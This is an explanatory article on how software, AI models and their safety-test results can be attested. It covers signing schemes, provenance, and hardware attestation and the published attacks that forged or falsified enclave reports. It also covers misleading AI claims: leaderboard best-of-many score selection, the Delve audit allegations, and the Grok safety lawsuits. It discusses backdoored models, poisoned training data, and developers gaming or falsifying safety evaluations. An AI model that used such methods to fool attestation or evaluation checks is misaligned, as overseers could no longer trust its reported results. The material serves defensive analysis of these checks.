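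If SolarWinds had built Orion on two servers and intruders had controlled only one, only that server's file would have contained the backdoor. The two files' hashes would have differed, and SolarWinds could have held back the release. An engineer quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, recommends pairing the release build with one or more validation builds for this reason. Outsiders can make the same comparison for open-source programs, but customers of a program like Orion, whose source code is secret, still depend on the publisher to do it.

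SolarWinds adopted a version of this method. The company says its new system runs each build in three isolated environments and verifies a signature at each step. It states in a separate guide that no single person has access to all three environments. An intruder would therefore have to break into all three and make the same change in each. Comparing the builds would still miss malicious code already in the source, because all three would include it.

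### Provenance: in-toto and SLSA

Matching hashes show that two builds agree, but they do not tell a customer which source code went in. For that the publisher can supply provenance, usually in a format called in-toto, which researchers at New York University began. An in-toto statement for a program might contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The file's name and its SHA-256 hash |
| Predicate type | "Build provenance" |
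| Predicate | The build service used, the exact version of the source code, the instructions followed and the outside components included |

The predicate is any type of claim about the subject. Alder's 2% result could be recorded this way, with the model's hash as the subject and the test result as the predicate. The signer puts the statement in a signed envelope so that nobody can change the claim or attach it to a different file without detection.

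A project can also sign a plan that lists the steps a release must go through and who may carry out each one. Each step produces a signed record of the hashes of its input and output files. If the review step approved source code with hash *c* but the build step used source code with hash *c′*, the customer's software rejects the release. This check can catch the kind of swap that happened at SolarWinds, but only if the intruder does not also control the program that records the hashes.

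Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google proposed in 2021, therefore grades provenance by how hard it is to falsify. Its levels for builds are:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | The publisher supplies provenance, which may be unsigned | Against mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Against changes to the file after the build |
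| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | Against tampering during the build |

At Level 3, the SolarWinds intruders would have had to break into the build service. If they had succeeded, the service would have signed false provenance for the backdoored program. The levels also do not cover source code quality, so a developer can write malicious software and build it at Level 3.

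### Spreading a key among several people

The Update Framework, a 2010 design for software updates, limits the damage from a stolen key by requiring signatures from several keys. The publisher signs a root file that lists the valid keys and sets a threshold, such as three signatures out of five. The customer's software rejects a new version of this file unless enough keyholders have signed it.

If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least three of the five is about:

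10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

If signing requires three of five keys and each key has a one in 100 chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker steals enough keys to sign is about one in 100,000. There are 10 ways to choose three keys out of five, and each set of three has a one in a million chance of being stolen. The publisher can also lose two keys and still sign a replacement list. This calculation assumes that thefts are independent. Real thefts are not, so the benefit is much smaller if all five keyholders keep their keys in the same building.

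The framework uses other keys for everyday tasks. One signs the list of current files and their hashes, and another signs a short-lived statement of which list is the latest. Without that statement, an attacker could keep offering customers an old version with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid.

Threshold signing with human approvers suits rare and important signatures. It could not have protected Microsoft's tokens, since people cannot approve every login. An evaluation company that signs a few dozen results a year could easily require three of its staff to approve each one. But the same faulty test could mislead all three, much as any number of signers at SolarWinds would have approved the backdoored update.

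### Sigstore: keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, largely removes the need to guard a key. As Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), a developer typically uses it as follows:

1. The developer's computer generates a new key pair.
2. The developer logs in with an account at a company such as Google or Microsoft and receives an identity token.
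3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that account, typically for ten minutes.
4. The developer signs the program's hash.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate, and returns a proof that the entry is in its Merkle tree.
6. The developer publishes the signature, certificate and proof with the program, and no longer needs the private key.

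The certificate will have expired by the time anyone downloads the program, but the log's timestamp shows that the developer signed while it was valid. A thief who finds the private key a day later cannot use it, so there is usually nothing to revoke. Microsoft's key, by contrast, still worked after seven years.

Sigstore moves the weak point to the developer's Google account, because anyone who takes it over can obtain a valid certificate. Sigstore also depends on companies like Microsoft to issue identity tokens only to the right people. The public log protects against both dangers if developers check it for signatures they did not make. Even a capable company may fail to check, as Cloudflare's experience with 1.1.1.1 showed.

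Meiklejohn and colleagues trace Sigstore's creation to the SolarWinds attack, but Sigstore alone would not have exposed that attack. SolarWinds would have signed the backdoored update through its own account, so anyone checking the log would have found an entry that the company recognised.

### Signing an AI model

Developers publish open models on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. Meiklejohn and colleagues collect evidence that these hubs have the same problems as software. Researchers have found more than a hundred malicious files on Hugging Face, some of which exploit a file format that can run code when a user loads the model. Impostors have uploaded models under names resembling those of well-known organisations. Another group of researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which a thief could have used to replace other people's models.

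Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with their own keys, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way. The main repository for Python software dropped such signatures in 2023 because few people used them and many could not be verified. Packages on Maven Central, a repository for Java software, are signed because the repository requires it. Certificate logging likewise spread once Chrome required it.

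The model-signing specification of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, is meant to make signing easier. A model often consists of dozens of files, and if each had its own signature, somebody could mix files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. The signing software therefore hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest as an in-toto statement. The publisher can sign with Sigstore or an ordinary long-lived key. To check the model, the customer's software verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares each hash with the manifest.

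Meiklejohn and colleagues, several of whom work on these tools, tested whether this is practical for very large models. Their software divides a big file into chunks *C1* to *Cn*, by default of one gigabyte each, and hashes them in parallel:

*h* = H(H(*C1*) ‖ … ‖ H(*Cn*))

On a machine with 128 virtual processors, signing a model of 48 gigabytes took 2.2 seconds. A model of 263 gigabytes took almost three minutes, because it did not fit in memory and the disk became the bottleneck. Llama 3.1 405B, with 2,276 gigabytes of files, took 32 minutes. Hashing took almost all of this time. The signature itself added about half a second, and verifying it took about six milliseconds. A customer also has to hash the files, so the check is slow for the largest models, but it takes little computation compared with running them. The tests largely remove the objection that signing requires too much computation,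 but few people may bother to do it.

NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The coalition calls NGC the first major hub to do so. NVIDIA helped write the specification and controls its own catalogue, so its example does not show that signing would be as easy for a hub with hundreds of thousands of independent publishers. Kaggle was working with Meiklejohn and colleagues to add signatures.

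### What a signed model proves

Suppose the hospital downloads Birch's model from a hub, along with a Sigstore signature. Its software checks the following points:

1. The hashes of the files match the manifest, so these are exactly the files that somebody signed.
2. The signature matches the public key in the certificate, so the signer held the corresponding private key.
3. The certificate names the account release@birch.example, so the signer was able to log in to that account at the time.
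4. The log contains the entry, so Birch can discover the signature if it came from an intruder.

Together these steps give good evidence of origin and integrity, provided that the hospital knows which account to expect, because an impostor with the account release@birch-models.example can produce an equally valid signature. A dishonest hub can no longer alter a signed model unnoticed, but it could offer an outdated version, or leave out the signature if the hospital does not require one.

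None of the four steps involves running the model, so the signature would be just as valid if Birch had trained it to behave badly whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. It would also be valid if an outsider had planted false material in the training data without Birch noticing. In that case Birch, like SolarWinds, would be signing in good faith a product that someone else had corrupted.

The hospital could learn more about the training data from provenance, but it would have to rely on Birch to be honest about that data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer publish a single hash that commits it to its whole training set. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the set without revealing the rest. In their test, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds. They acknowledge that the commitment does not prove that the developer trained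 the model on those entries, and they suggest proofs of training or attested hardware for that purpose.

Reproducible builds, the obvious way to check, work poorly for models. Repeating a training run can cost as much as the first one, and small differences in the order of calculations usually change the results slightly, so the hashes would not match even if everyone was honest.

Repeating a safety test takes much less work. If Alder's statement identified the model, the prompts and the grading software by their hashes, a second evaluator could run the same test. The model's answers would vary between runs, but if its true rate of harmful answers were 3%, two honest runs of 1,000 prompts would seldom differ by more than about 15 harmful answers. If Alder had measured 12% but signed a statement reporting 2%, the second evaluator would find about 100 more harmful answers than Alder reported.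 The second evaluator would need the model and the prompts, which companies often keep secret, and would repeat any error in Alder's grading software.

### Rules for accepting claims

The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, NVIDIA and IBM, distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, about how it was made, and about its other properties, such as a test score. Its guidance therefore covers Alder's attestation directly. It recommends that developers sign a model at the end of training and again on publication, since an insider could change it in between. It also recommends that customers verify the model on download and again just before loading it.

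The guidance states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but elsewhere it overstates what signing can do. It cites SolarWinds as a case of a leaked signing key, although SolarWinds itself signed the compromised update. It also argues that signing can make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to reconcile with laws that penalise negligent statements. A signature is more likely to help a claimant prove who made the statement.

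Its remedy for a false claim is for customers to trust the signer less afterwards. This works only if somebody discovers the falsehood and tells the other customers.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), from the University of Glasgow, proposes a gate that would apply such rules automatically to every model before an organisation trains, adapts or uses it. The gate checks signatures and provenance, ties each claim to the hash of the file, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the reasons. In the paper's example, the gate quarantines a model that comes from a public hub without a signing identity and in a format that can run code. Staff can then ask the publisher for a signature or a safer format.

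Tying claims to hashes would prevent substitution, at least for models that customers download. Tan and colleagues concede that scanning cannot reliably detect a subtle backdoor. They have published a plan for testing the gate, but no results. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score well on this measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless models matters just as much. That count could be high, since if only 2% of models have signatures, a gate that quarantined every unsigned model would stop 98 out of 100.

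Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, goes further and proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer the model gives. This is one person's internet draft, which any engineer can submit. It had no standing as a standard and expired in October 2026. Under the draft, when Birch rounds the model's numbers and so changes the hash, Birch would sign a statement linking the rounded version to the original and giving the size of the rounding error in each layer. A large error might indicate tampering, but a small one would not prove that the two versions behave alike.

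Elsewhere in the draft, a sample statement about training data has a field for whether the developer has licensed all the material, set to "true". A signature would prove that the developer made this claim, but it could easily make the claim seem more credible even if nobody had checked it.

All these checks need a file that the customer can hash, so they do not help a hospital that uses Birch's model over the internet.

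## Hardware that reports what it is running, and how it was broken, 2018–2026

If the hospital doesn't have the file to hash, the processor in Birch's server could hash it and sign the result. This kind of remote attestation usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner. Intel's SGX isolates single programs. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one server. Nvidia's graphics processors have a similar mode. Cloud companies rent out machines with these features to customers who want to process secrets on somebody else's hardware.

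### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe the roles that remote attestation systems have in common. Suppose the hospital wants to know what Birch's server is running:

1. When the server starts, code built into the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
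2. The hospital sends a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict.
3. The chip signs the measurements, the nonce and the version of its firmware (its built-in software) with a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. A verifier, which may be the hospital's own software or a separate service, checks the signature and the nonce. It also compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software should produce.
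5. The hospital, as the relying party, decides whether to send its data.

The signature in step 3 is:

*s* = Sign(chip's private key, measurements ‖ nonce ‖ firmware version)

If Birch saves a report in March, while the server runs the approved software, the nonce prevents it from presenting that report again in September. A timestamp would be less reliable, because many TEEs have no clock and would have to use one that Birch controls. But the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may be months old if the server has not restarted since they were taken.

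These reports also cover only what the server loaded at the start. Huang, Kao and colleagues point out in *EXIA* that an attacker can exploit a bug in a running program without changing its measurement. They propose also hashing everything that enters the protected program. This added 0.47% overhead when training a small language model, but it works only if the verifier knows what the inputs should be, so it would suit a safety test with a fixed list of prompts better than a public chatbot.

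### The chip maker in the place of the CA

The verifier needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip, not to a program imitating one. The chip maker therefore certifies each chip's key, and the verifier keeps the maker's public key in a list much like a browser's root store. The verifier follows the signatures from the report to the chip's certificate and then to the maker's key, as a browser does with a website's certificate.

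The chip maker has a role like that of a CA on the web, and the weakness is similar too: any CA could issue a certificate for any website, and any genuine chip can sign a report about any software. A thief who extracts the key from one chip can sign a report about software that the chip never loaded, and every verifier that accepts all of the maker's chips will accept the report. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can instead accept only particular chips, such as those on its own premises, because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in more ways.

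A chip maker is also harder to replace than a CA. DigiNotar's customers could buy certificates elsewhere, but a company whose verifier rejected Intel would have to stop using all its Intel servers. Verifiers reject outdated firmware instead. After the maker fixes a flaw, an updated chip signs with a new key, and the maker's certificate for that key includes the new firmware version. A verifier that requires this version rejects chips that still have the flaw, as long as attackers can't obtain the new key too.

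### Attestation keys stolen by software, 2018–2020

In August 2018, researchers from KU Leuven and several other universities published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX. It exploited the way processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. An attacker only had to be able to run software on the machine. The researchers extracted attestation keys from ordinary Intel PC processors and could then sign reports for programs that had never run inside SGX. To protect users' privacy, Intel's signatures hid which chip made them, so a verifier could not trace a forged report to the compromised chip. Intel released updates and gave updated machines new attestation keys.

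In June 2020, researchers at the universities of Michigan and Adelaide published SGAxe, which used a related flaw to extract the key again, from a machine that had the updates against earlier attacks. Intel again repaired the flaw and renewed the keys. It accepted responsibility both times because it had promised that SGX would withstand hostile software on the same machine.

### Cheap attacks on a server's memory, 2024–2026

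Intel later dropped SGX from its PC processors and concentrated on servers, which need far more protected memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel weakened the encryption of that memory to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The same data at the same address now always encrypts to the same value, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. The processor also no longer checks that data is current, so it accepts an old value that someone has put back.

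In December 2024, researchers used $10 worth of equipment to exploit a weakness of this kind in AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek. In their attack, BadRAM, a memory module misreported its size to the processor. An attacker who controlled the server could then make an altered virtual machine produce the report of an unaltered one. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory when the server starts.

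In September 2025 some of the same researchers got around that check with Battering RAM, an attack that uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven put its cost at less than 50 euros. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on, as its makers told The Hacker News (2025), so a check at start-up finds nothing wrong. The attack worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. It required brief access to the motherboard, which data-centre maintenance staff have.

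WireTap, published within days of Battering RAM, only read the data travelling to and from memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the attack to extract an SGX attestation key. They told The Hacker News (2025) that this "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

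In October 2025 Chuang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on WireTap, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their equipment also cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker has to control the server's operating system and fit the hardware, which takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The team extracted a key from a server that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could forge any SGX or TDX report on any computer, much as Stuxnet's makers had used stolen keys to sign its drivers.

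The team also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running their own work unprotected, by presenting a report from a graphics processor in another computer. This was substitution, since the report accurately described the machine it came from. The results for AMD were more limited. Chuang and colleagues report extracting attestation keys only from Intel hardware, although a timeline by Unmitigated Risk states that TEE.fail extracted them from AMD hardware too. On AMD's newest servers, the team extracted the signing keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine. That is a serious leak, but those keys don't let an attacker sign reports as the chip.

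In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went further by showing how to tamper with DDR5 memory instead of only reading it. The attack uses an interposer that costs $159 in parts and takes one visit to the server to install. The interposer makes the memory miss selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

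On TDX, the researchers replaced the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report for the wrong software. They did not need to steal a key, so the result was a false attestation rather than a forgery. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, which stopped the researchers from reading other customers' virtual machines but not from falsifying the report on their own. DDRop also interfered with virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers falsified reports only on TDX.

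### What Intel and AMD answered

Intel (2025) said that physical attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It acknowledged that both could expose SGX attestation keys but did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It said the stronger integrity mode on its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, but did not change its position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, also because it considers such physical attacks out of scope.

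Both companies had stated these limits years before the attacks, so they were not inventing an excuse. Neither can easily fix existing servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how current processors encrypt memory, so these machines will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

AMD has sometimes fixed flaws that its security promise doesn't cover. In December 2025 it released firmware against an attack that could run an intruder's code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notes that the attack required physical access and calls the fix "defense-in-depth". Whether customers get a fix may therefore depend as much on how hard the fix is to make as on what the design promised.

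### Attacks within the makers' promise, 2025–2026

Other attacks broke protections that the makers do promise. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD had used an insecure hash to check updates to its processors' internal code, so an attacker could load malicious code on a machine with SEV-SNP. In 2008, researchers had exploited a weak hash to forge a CA's certificate. A year after Google's disclosure, Intel announced several TDX flaws it had found with Google's help. One could lead to full compromise, according to SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026).

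*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan servers that extracts the seed for a chip's attestation keys. The chip derives a separate key from this seed for each firmware version. An attacker with the seed could presumably calculate the keys for later versions too, so requiring the latest firmware would not protect a verifier. AMD would have to revoke that chip's certificates, as a CA does when someone steals a website's private key.

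Mior, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, also produces false reports. The attacker needs control of the server's hypervisor, which runs its virtual machines, and of its BIOS, which starts it up, plus a device such as a graphics card. The attack sends some of the chip's start-up work to that device instead of the main memory, which leaves important protections unset (*Mior*, 2026). The researchers then used a malicious virtual machine to get valid reports describing a harmless one. They tested one latest-generation AMD processor and think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

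Mior falls within SEV-SNP's threat model, because AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the BIOS may be hostile. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the platform update in December. Customers have to wait for their server's maker to pass on the update, so some machines will probably remain exposed well into 2027.

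Skyfall, made public the same week by researchers from ETH Zurich and Google, reads secrets out of AMD processors using only software. Of the three demonstrations listed in *SKYFALL*, one extracted data from a protected virtual machine, and none falsified a report.

### When the machine's owner is the party being checked

The makers exclude physical attacks, which is reasonable for most of their customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers and other tenants. The cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its customers. Chuang and colleagues agree that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres with a trustworthy operator. But they found that many services use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

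Suppose Alder's safety result depends on a report from a server in Birch's building. Birch owns the hypervisor and the BIOS, can open the case, and profits from a good result. An interposer costs very little compared with the value of a large contract. Intel's stronger integrity mode would not stop Birch from falsifying the report on its own virtual machine. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract or change its attestation keys, a standard that a server TEE under its owner's physical control does not meet.

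Birch would still need skilled staff to cheat and would have to rely on their silence, so the report has some value. It would expose an honest mistake, such as loading the wrong version of the model, and stop a casual cheat. But it is weak evidence that a determined company hasn't cheated.

People who rely on TEEs may not know about this limit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Intel and AMD do not promise this for their server processors. RAND attributes the claim to Vaultody, but readers may well give it more weight because it appears in a RAND guide.

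One remedy is to keep the server somewhere its owner can't tamper with it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors in known places. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well a machine is physically protected, and says that a platform's owners can identify it by its certificates during attestation. The hospital then has to trust whoever runs the data centre, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. It may still be better off if the operator has no stake in Birch's result.

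*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) recommends supporting both Intel's and AMD's hardware, so that a compromise of one maker would not invalidate proofs from the other. This would help if someone stole one maker's master key, but it would help less against Birch, which could buy both kinds of server and tamper with each.

### WhatsApp: valid reports from a compromised system

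A report can mislead even if nobody has broken the chip. The security company Trail of Bits found several examples when it reviewed a system Meta built for WhatsApp. Meta can't read WhatsApp messages, which are encrypted between users, but it wanted to offer AI features such as message summaries. So it processes the messages inside TEEs from AMD and Nvidia, and the WhatsApp app checks a report before sending anything. Meta owns the machines, and the check is meant to stop Meta from reading the messages on them.

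Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* lists 28 issues, eight of them highly severe. In four cases the app would have accepted a report from a system that an attacker had compromised:

| Flaw | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement | Make it run malicious code at start-up | The system rejects dangerous settings and unusual characters |
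| The measurement left out the tables that describe the server's hardware | Invent a device with access to protected memory | A new start-up program checks the tables, and tampering changes the measurement |
| The app believed the firmware's own account of its version | Run old firmware with a known flaw and pass it off as new | The app reads the version from AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no nonce or timestamp | Steal one server's keys and report, then impersonate it indefinitely | Each report includes a random number from the user's connection |

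The last two repairs make the system follow the general design, in which the maker certifies the version and a nonce shows that the report is fresh. The repair for the hardware tables is also thorough, because it includes them in the measurement. The first repair is weaker in principle because Meta filters the configuration files instead of measuring them, so users depend on Meta having thought of every dangerous setting.

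Before the launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left eight minor ones unresolved, for reasons that Trail of Bits published. Because SEV-SNP does not fully protect against physical attacks, Meta also had to restrict which processors the system would trust. It published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs, where outsiders can look for any that should not be there.

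Outsiders also need reproducible builds to determine which source code a measurement corresponds to. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult. Without it, users can confirm that the server runs the software Meta approved, but must trust Meta about what that software does.

Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in Meta's implementation, not in the idea of a TEE. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden points to a possible flaw in the remote attestation protocol itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how an attacker can divert a connection so that the user's device checks a genuine server's report but encrypts its data for a compromised server. A nonce does not prevent this form of substitution, because the genuine server will sign a fresh report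 on request.

The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to the connection, and none stopped the diversion. SC Media lists Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's system for WhatsApp among those affected. The underlying problem is that the protocol checks which software a server runs but not which server it is. A working group on this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the web's technical standards, is using mathematical proofs to test new designs.

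## AI test results and compliance reports that misled, 2024–2026

Meta repaired most of the flaws in WhatsApp's system before its launch, but other misleading claims about AI reached customers and the public. None of the best-documented cases was a forgery in the strict sense, because nobody stole a signing key or tampered with a chip.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these contests, which it calls battles, into a score for each model. On the usual scale, the scores *a* and *b* of two models predict how often the first will win:

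P(first model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))

A model with a lead of 50 points should therefore win about 57% of its battles against the other.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million head-to-head comparisons on Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. They found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score they liked. In a sample from early 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some companies knew about the option.

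A score depends partly on luck, because only a limited number of people vote on each model. To measure this, the researchers entered the same model twice in March 2025 without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap. If those margins are the usual 95% ranges, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points. Publishing the better of two identical entries would then add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 20, without any improvement in the model.

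Real versions also differ in quality, which widens the spread. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The highest of several noisy measurements is too high on average, so the effect certainly inflates scores, but by an uncertain amount on the real leaderboard.

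When a company tests 27 versions and sells the best one, the published score misleads because readers do not know about the other 26, even though the product may be better. Alder's lowest count out of ten runs would mislead for the same reason.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after one of their models appeared in unusually few battles. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about their complaints of unfair treatment, but it hardly affects their argument about picking the best score, which rests on arithmetic. They want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private tests, for example to three versions per company at a time.

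Companies also learned from the prompts that visitors typed. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The same could happen with a safety test if Birch saw enough of Alder's prompts to train on similar ones.

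Meta released a different variant of Llama 4 from the one it had ranked on the leaderboard, so the score described a model that customers did not get. Singh and colleagues warn that the leaderboard does not guarantee that a ranked version matches the one a company offers to the public. Because anyone could download Llama 4, a hash of the tested model published beside the score would have let people detect the difference. For models that companies offer only over the internet, outsiders would need other methods, such as statistical comparisons of the models' answers.

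The same model can earn very different scores under different test settings. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. The official test software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its memory. Both scores are correct for their settings. A company selling a capable model will prefer the higher score, but in a test for dangerous abilities it benefits from a low score and has less reason to look for better settings. A signed statement that listed only the hashes of the model and the prompts would fit either score, so it would need to record the settings too.

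### Delve: the allegations

Large companies often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion of the supplier's security measures. ISO 27001 is a similar international standard. These reports are a close precedent for AI safety attestations because the supplier pays for the audit and the customer cannot easily repeat it.

Delve, founded in 2023, sold software meant to speed up such audits. The process normally takes six to twelve months, and Delve promised the same result in days, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, backed Delve, which raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*.

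Somebody emailed a few hundred of Delve's clients to say that a public spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. People at several clients then compared their experiences and published an account, *Delve*, in March 2026 under the pseudonym DeepDelver. They allege that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence (DeepDelver, 2026). The profession's independence rules bar anyone who helps a company set up its controls from also judging them.

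DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months used one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without checking them. Delve had advertised auditors based in the United States, but according to DeepDelver they were Indian firms operating through American shell companies. Delve's software allegedly offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

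DeepDelver's employer could publish a web page describing its security before it had done any work. The page listed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, and exercises in recovering lost data. DeepDelver says the company had done neither. DeepDelver also admits that the company knew its new security policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway because it did not have time to rewrite them.

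WeMoral says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. ComplianceHub gives the number examined as "493 or 494", probably because others confused the total with the number that matched. It also describes the leaked documents as drafts. A conclusion written in advance is less damning in a draft, if an auditor later tests the evidence and is willing to change the text. The similarity of the drafts does not show whether the auditors did so.

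If the allegations are true, the auditors signed false attestations, and a client's untested claims about itself passed through Delve and an audit firm and reached the client's customers as an independent opinion. DigiNotar's auditor, by contrast, had inspected the company, although others relied too heavily on the inspection.

### Delve: the denial and what followed

Delve denied fabricating audit reports. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates are common in auditing and could explain both identical descriptions of tests and a repeated typing error. They would not explain board minutes for meetings that never happened, but the evidence for those minutes comes mainly from DeepDelver and other anonymous clients.

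Delve's chief executive called the allegations misleading and, according to WeMoral, described the source as a hacker. On 28 March a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. WeMoral notes that no insider has come forward by name. Staying anonymous is understandable given the risks, but it makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

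Delve faced business consequences before any official finding. Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to competitors. Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and a class action followed. A class action doesn't prove its claims, so the accusations of fraud remain allegations.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be legally liable if the certifications are flawed. Clients that trusted their auditor would then be in much the same position as the notaries who had bought genuine certificates from DigiNotar, though clients that knowingly adopted false policies would deserve less sympathy.

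LiteLLM, an AI gateway, also obtained certifications through Delve. A gateway is software that passes a company's requests to many AI models. LiteLLM was displaying the certifications when it was hit by malware. This does not prove that they were false, since a company with sound security and an honest audit can still suffer an attack. But a gateway handles its customers' prompts and often their access keys, so customers who relied on the certifications without checking further put that data at risk.

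### Safety promises about Grok

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits over safety claims about Grok, the chatbot that began at Elon Musk's company xAI. The defendants are SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The states allege that the companies told users their products were safe and their safeguards effective, while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented.

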